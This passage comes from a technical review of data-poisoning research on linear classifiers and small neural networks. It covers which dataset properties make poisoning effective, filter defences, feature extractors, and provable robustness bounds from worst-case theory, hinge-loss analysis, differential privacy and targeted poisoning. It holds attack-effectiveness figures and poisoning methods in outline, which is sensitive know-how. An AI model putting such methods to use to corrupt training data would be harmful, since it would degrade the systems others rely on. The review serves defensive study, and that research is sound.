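| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
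| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The IMDB figure comes from an earlier paper that attacked a defended model, so the attack might do more damage to an undefended one. The filtered version of Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. Removing them cut the clean error almost to zero but left the dataset just as vulnerable, so a low clean error doesn't show that a dataset is hard to poison.

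In the one-dimensional example, the last column equals m/u. With a free weight, an even split flips the sign exactly when the poison ratio exceeds this value. IMDB and the two versions of Enron are the most vulnerable datasets in the table and the only ones where the value is below the 3% that the attacks used. With many features, the learner can use other directions, so the value is a rough guide, not a proven threshold.

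Two normal distributions describe Enron's scores poorly. If they fit well, a separation of 1.18 times the spread would imply a clean error of about 28%, but the actual error is 2.9%. A few emails with very high or low scores may account for much of the spread. The ratio still marks Enron as vulnerable, but the exact theorem doesn't explain why.

Adult fits the pattern only when the test points are limited to those the clean model classifies correctly. On all test points, its ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. The researchers argue that the correctly classified points are the relevant ones because only they can become new mistakes. This is reasonable for measuring added error, but leaving out existing mistakes also makes a dataset with many of them look better separated. Even on the correctly classified points, Adult has the best ratios in the table,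 but its error increases more than that of either MNIST 1–7 or MNIST 6–9.

The table has only eight rows, and three of them are pairs of digits from the same collection and two are versions of Enron. The rows show a correlation, and Suya and colleagues say that they have not established a cause.

### Changing one property at a time

A few experiments come closer to a causal test. In the clearest one, the researchers let the poison images for MNIST 1–7 have pixel values above 1. Such images are invalid in practice, but allowing them increases the constraint size without changing the clean data or the clean model.

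| Highest pixel value allowed in the poison | Separation / constraint size | Error added by 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

Much of MNIST 1–7's resistance to poisoning comes from the limit on pixel values. With a limit of 5, the dataset has the same ratio of separation to constraint size as Dogfish, and poisoning lowers accuracy by almost exactly as much.

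This result also distinguishes the explanation from a more general one, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The conjecture is that the best possible learner can tolerate a number of poisoned points proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to get a given test point right. Allowing brighter poison images doesn't change the clean data or n, yet the damage to the SVM rises more than sixfold. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which is about the best possible learner rather than an undefended SVM, but it shows that n alone isn't enough to predict how poisoning affects a particular learner.

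Changing the spread is harder. The researchers replaced MNIST 1–7 images far from the clean boundary with copies of the closest 3%, chosen from those classified correctly. With ten copies of each, the ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The ratio of separation to constraint size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the rise in error can't be attributed to the first ratio alone.

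When the pixel limit was 2, the second ratio was also 0.12, but separation over spread was still 6.25, and the attack added only 3.6 points. The attack in the other experiment added 8.1, which suggests that the spread has an effect of its own. Some of that difference may be an artefact. Images were copied in the test set too, so a single image that the poisoned model gets wrong can count several times.

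Filters that remove suspicious points offer another test, because they shrink the admissible set. Suya and colleagues combined a filter that removes points far from their class centre with one that removes points far from it along the line joining the two class centres. On Enron, 3% poison raised the error to 28.8% with the filters and 34.8% without them. The filters increased the ratio of separation to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. On Dogfish, they roughly halved the added error, from about 8 percentage points to 4.3.

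For MNIST 1–7, the researchers used 10% poison, because 3% did too little damage to show a difference. The filters cut the error added by the attack from 7.7 points to 1.0, but doubled the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. Overall, the total error after the attack fell from 8.9% to 3.4%.

With the filters, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same ratio of separation to constraint size, 0.11 and 0.12. Yet the attack added 25.6 points on Enron and only 4.3 on Dogfish. Less room for poison evidently gives little protection when the scores within each class are widely spread.

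### Do better features help?

A defender usually can't change the data, but may be able to change the features a linear model uses. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell ships from trucks in CIFAR-10, using features from ResNet-18 at several stages of its training and from LeNet, a much smaller network. The attacker could insert poison features directly, as long as each stayed within the range of the clean data.

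As the ResNet-18 trained for longer, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. Across the extractors, each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the added error. The extractors' training data included ships and trucks, which gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. When the researchers left out both classes, the correlation was −0.66 for separation over spread and −0.90 for separation over constraint size. Each correlation is based on only a handful of extractors. In *NeurIPS 2023*, a blog post on the work, Suya (2023) presents better extractors as a way to make data harder to poison, but the paper describes this only as a possibility.

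The 2024 attacks on fixed extractors give less reason for optimism. Lu and colleagues also tested a third, more accurate extractor, a vision transformer. The table shows the accuracy lost to 3% poison, in percentage points. In the last column, the attacker must supply images that resemble clean ones; for the second and third extractors, the researchers discarded any abnormal images the attack produced.

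| Extractor | Clean accuracy | Loss from inserted features | Loss from images in the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 93.0% | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| Vision transformer | 98.9% | 46.5 | 6.3 |

The more accurate extractors were no harder to poison, and they lost more accuracy when the attacker inserted features directly. This doesn't directly contradict the ship and truck experiment, because the attacker could insert features outside the clean range at this ratio, and Lu and colleagues did not compute the two ratios. An extractor can give high accuracy and still leave an attacker a lot of room to place poisoned points.

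The limits on the images made a much larger difference than the choice of extractor. For ResNet-50, discarding the 12% of poison images with abnormal values cut the loss from 21.5 points to 7.2. With a looser similarity requirement, discarding 18% cut it from 33.5 points to 6.7. Constraint size is thus the part of the explanation that has the most experimental support and that a defender can most easily control.

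### More classes and other learners

A dataset with many classes can be vulnerable even if some pairs of its classes are not. At 3% poison, logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits lost 22.9 points, compared with 1.8 for telling 1s from 7s. To extend their measures to many classes, Suya and colleagues use the pair with the lowest ratio of separation to spread, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest pair. For logistic regression, that ratio is 1.15, about the same as Enron's. For a ten-digit SVM, it is higher, at 2.23, and the model lost 8.0 points, but filters also helped protect it.

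For neural networks, the measures are applied to the features that reach the last layer. This works when the networks are similar. With small convolutional networks, the separation is 4.58 times the spread on MNIST but only 0.24 times on CIFAR-10. An attack added 1.1 points of error on MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10.

The measures fail when the networks differ. Gradient Canceling added 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 9.6 on MNIST with the small network. CIFAR-10 should have been harder to poison because its ratios were higher, 6.36 against 4.58 for spread and 0.24 against 0.10 for constraint size. The measures may fail here because the ratios use features learned on clean data, while the poison also changes the features when the whole network trains on it. The estimate of constraint size also relies on clean features and may understate what a poison image can produce.

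Even among simple models, which dataset is harder to poison can depend on the model. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels. A linear SVM lost 2.8 points of accuracy on MNIST and 5.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Logistic regression showed the reverse order, losing 2.4 points on MNIST and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence is weak, because the difference for logistic regression is ten test images out of 2,000, and random labels are a much weaker attack than optimised poison. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point on either dataset, even with 20% of the labels wrong.

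## Which learners come with a proof that they withstand poison?

The evidence that MNIST 1–7 resists poisoning comes from attacks that did little damage, and a stronger attack could overturn it. Some learners instead come with a proof that they withstand poisoning. Such a proof has to cover every bad model and assume something about the data, the attacker or the aim, because what any learner can withstand in the worst case is strictly limited.

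### The worst case

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider a setting where each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state can supply any example. They prove that if η is e/(1 + e) or more, no learner can guarantee an error below e on every dataset.

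The proof uses two candidate rules, A and B, and four inputs. Both rules label input v positive and input x negative. They disagree about two rare inputs: A labels u positive and w negative, and B does the opposite. Suppose the learner wants an error below 10%, and 10% of the clean examples in each class are the rare input that belongs there. The attacker adds the other rare input with the wrong label. With 1,000 clean positive examples and 100 poison ones, the learner sees this:

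| Examples labelled positive | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| u | 100 clean | 100 poison |
| v | 900 clean | 900 clean |
| w | 100 poison | 100 clean |

The two columns contain the same data, and the attacker can do the same with the negative examples. Any label the learner gives u is wrong under one of the two rules, and the learner then misclassifies 10% of a class. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

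Here the poisoned share is 100/1,100, or e/(1 + e), so the poison ratio is exactly e. At a poison ratio of 3%, therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below 3% in the worst case. This limit applies to learners, while the lower bounds on poison counts apply to attackers. It holds for any class of rules that contains a pair like A and B, including linear classifiers with two or more features.

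Kearns and Li also show that the limit is nearly the best possible for finite classes of rules. Given enough data, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes gets an error below e if the malicious share is below e/4. But finding that rule may take far too long. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) reviews results showing that, even if some linear classifier is almost perfect on the data, finding one that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast method exists if the share of bad examples is of order e/d, where d is the number of features. It fits a classifier to each of many small samples, in the hope that one sample contains no bad examples, and keeps the classifier that does best on fresh data.

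### Why ordinary data can be easier

The construction relies on rare inputs that the rest of the data doesn't help classify. Ordinary datasets often have more structure. For the thousand points on a line, with inputs between −1 and 1, an attacker with 500 poison points cannot cause any errors, although the worst-case limit at that ratio is 50% error.

Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, also points out that the limit of e/(1 + e) makes no assumptions about how the inputs are distributed or how far apart the classes are, so a learner may do better when such assumptions hold.

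### Points with plenty of company

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, found conditions under which an ordinary SVM withstands poison without any added defence. All inputs, clean or poisoned, have length at most 1. The learner minimises the total hinge loss, with a cap on the length of the weight vector in place of a regulariser. The result depends on three quantities:

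- **The separation γ.** There is a direction along which every clean signed input extends at least γ. (Talwar calls this the margin; it is measured with a weight vector of length 1.) The cap on the weights is 1/γ, just enough for that direction to give every clean point zero loss.
- **The density ρ.** Take any direction and any new clean point. The training points whose signed inputs extend almost equally far along that direction, within γ/2 either way, form a thin slab that Talwar calls a pancake. The pancake is dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean training points. In every direction, all but a small share β of new points must have a dense pancake.
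- **The pull S.** This is the length of the longest vector that one can get by adding up the signed inputs of some or all of the poison points.

If there are N clean points and

N × ρ × 0.87γ > S,

then the SVM misclassifies at most a share β of new clean data. The 0.87 comes from the thickness of the pancake, and a thinner one brings it closer to 1.

Under the stationarity condition, the pulls on the weights must cancel at the minimum. Suppose training returns a weight vector w that misclassifies a new point with a dense pancake in the direction of w. The clean points in that pancake have almost the same score as the misclassified point, so their margins are at most 1/2. The hinge loss has its full slope there, so each of these points pulls the weights towards the good direction with a force of at least γ. No clean point pulls the opposite way, because all clean signed inputs have a positive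 component in the good direction. The total pull from the clean points is therefore at least N × ρ × γ. Only the poison can cancel it, so w can't be the minimum if S is too small.

The argument changes slightly if w is as long as the cap allows, because the gradients then have to cancel only in directions perpendicular to w. Talwar uses the part of the good direction perpendicular to w. Each point in the pancake still pulls along this part with at least 0.87γ, and clean points that extend the wrong way along it have margins above 1, so they don't pull.

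This argument uses the same balance of gradients that gave the minimum poison count for a single target. But it holds for any w that misclassifies such a point, so it limits even an attacker who would accept any bad model.

On the thousand points, with inputs between −1 and 1, every clean signed input is +1, so γ is 1 and even an infinitely thin pancake contains all the clean points. The condition becomes 1,000 > S, which exactly matches the true minimum for these inputs.

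Talwar's proof works even if training reaches only a small gradient rather than an exact minimum, and the loss doesn't have to be convex. The loss must have a steep slope at low margins and zero slope above margin 1, so the logistic loss qualifies only if it is cut off at margin 1.

### Flipped labels and arbitrary points

How much poison the SVM withstands depends on how large S can get. An attacker who can add arbitrary points can repeat one point of length 1, which makes S equal to the poison count. The tolerated poison ratio is then 0.87 × ρ × γ. For example, with γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the SVM withstands 43 poison points per 1,000 clean ones. The guarantee shrinks in proportion to the separation, which tends to be small when there are many features.

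An attacker who can only flip labels has to use inputs already in the data. Talwar assumes that these inputs come from a few log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked, thin-tailed distributions that includes the bell curve. The inputs are spread over d dimensions, so a typical one extends only about 1/√d in any given direction. Even if the attacker chooses which labels to flip, the flipped points mostly pull in different directions, so S is close to the number of flips divided by √d, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features, each flip contributes about a hundredth of what an arbitrary point can.

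If γ is also at least a constant times 1/√d, the SVM withstands a constant share of flipped labels regardless of the number of features, provided that the centres of the distributions aren't too far from the origin compared with γ. Its error on clean data can be far smaller than the share of flipped labels. Even when there is no gap between the classes, most random points lie about 1/√d from the boundary. The theorem therefore requires a separation only a constant factor larger, but requires it at every clean point. Clean points too close to the boundary count as poison.

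These results are hard to apply to a particular dataset. Talwar doesn't give the constant for flipped labels. The general argument that a training sample has dense pancakes requires more than eight training points per feature, and Dogfish has fewer than one. The proof needs dense pancakes only in the direction of the model that training returned, so a defender with clean validation data has an easier option.

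### Where convex losses fail

Without dense pancakes, a large separation isn't enough. According to both Talwar and Shen, Long and Servedio proved in 2011 that a learner minimising a convex loss can withstand a malicious share of at most order e × γ in the worst case.

For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 clean signed inputs are at (1, 0) and the other ten are at (0, 0.1), so the separation is just under 0.1. The attacker adds two points with signed input (0, −1), and the learner minimises the hinge loss. Each of the ten points at (0, 0.1) pulls the second weight up with a force of 0.1, for a total of 1. The two poison points pull it down with a total force of 2 until it reaches −1, where their loss is zero. The ten points at (0, 0.1) are then on the wrong side, so a poison ratio of 0.2% has caused an error of 1%.

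The worst-case limit of Kearns and Li would allow a learner to do better here. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would misclassify the two poison points and get the ten clean ones right. The hinge loss instead gives longer inputs more influence. Talwar's theorem is consistent with this, because the ten points form their own pancake, which contains only 1% of the data. With ρ = e, the tolerated ratio falls to about e × γ, which has the same form as the limit for convex losses.

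The hinge loss can also fail without any unusual points. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, consider inputs spread evenly over a disc. Each label may flip with a probability that depends on the input but never exceeds a small limit. The best classifier is still linear, but for any limit above zero, some pattern of flips keeps hinge-loss training from approaching that classifier, even with unlimited data.

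The pattern uses a second boundary at an angle to the best one. A label is flipped only if the two boundaries classify the point differently and the point is closer to the second boundary than to the best one. A flipped label adds more hinge loss the farther the point lies from the boundary, so many of these flips add more loss to the best classifier than to the tilted one. The theorem doesn't give the size of the extra error. It is consistent with Talwar's result, because the disc has points right up to the boundary, leaving no gap between the classes.

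Awasthi and colleagues avoid the problem by solving a series of hinge-loss problems, each restricted to a narrower band around the current boundary. Their proof holds only if each label flips with a probability below about two in a million.

### Reducing the weight of outliers

Talwar's guarantee is weak against an attacker who repeats one arbitrary point. Shen's learner counters this by giving each training point a weight between 0 and 1 before minimising the hinge loss. It chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the squared inputs stays below some limit σ² in every direction. Points that accumulate in one direction exceed this limit unless their weights are low. The Sever defence is similar, but it deletes points instead of reducing their weights.

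With the weights, a malicious share η of the n points has a total pull of at most n × σ × √η in any direction, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under Shen's assumptions, σ is of the same order as the separation γ, and the clean points in a dense pancake pull back with a force of order n × ρ × γ. The separation cancels, so the learner withstands a constant share of malicious points, however small the separation or the target error.

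The constant in the theorem is 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. With 1,000 features, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 14 trillion training examples. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants but notes that this approach can't bring the tolerated share close to one half. The result mainly shows how tolerance scales and doesn't yet certify any realistic training run.

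Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, limit the sum of the absolute weights to reduce the amount of data needed when only s of the d features matter. The number of examples then grows with s² and only with a power of log d. Their theorem tolerates a poisoned share of 2⁻²⁸. They say that more careful constants would give 2⁻⁹/k² for data with k clusters, which is about 0.2% for a single cluster.

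| Learner | Assumption about the clean data | What the attacker supplies | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Arbitrary points | Must be below e/(1 + e) |
| Any that minimises a convex loss | Separation γ | Arbitrary points | At most of order e × γ |
| Hinge loss | Separation γ, dense pancakes | Arbitrary points | Tolerates order γ |
| Hinge loss | A few log-concave clusters, γ at least of order 1/√d | Flipped labels | Tolerates a constant |
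| Reweighted hinge loss | Much the same | Arbitrary points | Tolerates a constant |

### Learners that add noise for privacy

Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in the training data by making the learner random. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of models, the probability that training returns a model in that set differs by a factor of at most exp(a). A smaller value of a, the privacy parameter, means more privacy.

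The same promise limits an attacker, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise some cost that is never negative, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a target. Changing one record can lower the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by a factor of at most exp(a). The expected cost is the sum of these probabilities over all levels, so it also falls by a factor of at most exp(a). The attacker can change k records one at a time, which lowers the expected cost by a factor of at most exp(k × a). Cutting it by a factor of r therefore takes at least

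k ≥ (1/a) × log r

changed records. With a = 0.1, cutting the cost to a hundredth takes at least 47 changes.

The bound covers attackers who add, delete or alter records. It also covers attackers with no target model, because k changes can multiply the expected test error by at most exp(k × a). With a = 0.1, raising the error from 1% to 10% takes at least 24 changes, whatever the data. If a stays fixed, this minimum doesn't grow with the dataset, so 24 records may be a negligible share of a large one.

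Many private learners meet a weaker definition that allows the probabilities to differ by a further small amount δ. The theorem then requires the attacker's cost to have an upper limit, and its lower bound on that cost falls to zero once the attacker has changed enough records. With a = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and an initial cost at half its upper limit, this happens at 86 records.

This protection reduces accuracy because the learner has to add noise. One standard method, output perturbation, trains as usual and then adds random noise to the weights, in proportion to the most that one record can move them, divided by a. On the thousand points, with the hinge loss, C_R = 0.01 and inputs between −1 and 1, ordinary training returns a weight of 1, and one record can move the weight by at most 0.2. With a = 0.1, the usual noise turns the weight negative 30% of the time, and the model then gets every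 point wrong even without an attack. With a = 1, this happens only 0.34% of the time, but the bound is weaker, guaranteeing only that an attacker must change at least five records to raise the expected error to 50%. More data reduces the loss of accuracy for a given a. With 10,000 clean points, a = 0.1 gives the same 0.34%, and the bound rises to 50 records.

The true minimum can be much higher. In the example with 1,000 points, ordinary training still returns a weight of 1 after an attacker changes 490 records, so the expected error doesn't change. Ma and colleagues also found that their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit and that privacy seemed to protect learners better than the theory predicts.

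### Protecting a single prediction

An attacker who knows which test point matters can design the poison around it. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) considers such an attacker, who can both insert and remove training examples. It conjectures that, on average, a number of changes proportional to N/n is enough to reduce any learner's chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess. Here N is the size of the training set, and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data and always give the same answer.

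Wang and colleagues prove this for three kinds of task:

- **Memorising labels.** There are m inputs, and the label of one tells the learner nothing about the others. Learning a given label takes on the order of m examples, and the attacker changes on the order of N/m.
- **Matching inputs to labels.** There are k inputs and k labels, each input has a different label, and the learner has to find out which is which. The quantities are of order k and N/k.
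- **Bell-shaped classes.** Each of k classes is a round cloud of points with an unknown centre. The attacker has to change a share of order Δ/k, where Δ is close to zero if the test point is almost as near to the second-closest centre as to the closest one.

The last proof resembles Kearns and Li's. It constructs a second plausible world that is close to the real one but gives the test point a different label. The closer the two worlds are, the more clean examples the learner needs to tell them apart, and the fewer examples the attacker has to change to make one look like the other.

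If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor when it uses the most data-efficient learner for each part. Splitting N examples into parts of size n gives N/n votes, and the attacker must corrupt a constant share of them. Following this logic, Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. This roughly doubled the number of changes the defence provably withstands on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

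The conjecture is much less informative about overall test error. Suya and colleagues argue that it overestimates what indiscriminate attackers can do, because different test points may need different poison sets. In the memorisation task, an extreme case, 100,000 training examples cover 1,000 inputs. About 100 wrong labels are enough to spoil the prediction for any one input, but spoiling all 1,000 predictions requires changing the whole dataset.

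Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, determine how many test points are vulnerable in this way. The attacker sees the test point before replacing up to a share η of the training examples. The number of vulnerable points depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers without an offset, d equals the number of features.

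If some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error under poisoning is of order d × η. One learner keeps its error to that order against every attacker. For every learner, there is a data distribution on which an attacker can force an error of that order. With 100 features and 0.01% of the examples replaced, d × η is 1%, so about 1% of test points are vulnerable, ignoring constants.

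The factor d arises because the attacker knows the test point. Suppose d unrelated inputs each make up a share η of the data. An attacker with a budget of η can rewrite every copy of whichever input is tested, so all d inputs are vulnerable. An attacker who must choose the poison before knowing the test point can spoil only one of them. Kearns and Li assume the test point is unknown, so the best achievable error for finite classes in their setting is of order η, without the factor d.

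The optimal learner also gives a certificate with each prediction, showing how many replaced examples that prediction can withstand. However, the model it returns is generally outside the original class. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues give a method that returns a linear classifier, but its guarantee is weaker, of order d³ × η.

Learners have weaker guarantees when no rule is perfect. If the best rule has error OPT, then for any learner that doesn't use randomness, there is a case where an attacker can force an error of at least 2 × OPT, even if the class contains only two rules. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the best randomised learners can limit the extra error above OPT to order √(d × η), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can guarantee a better rate. With 100 features and 0.01% of the examples replaced, that is about 10 percentage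 points of extra error, compared with 1 when a perfect rule exists.
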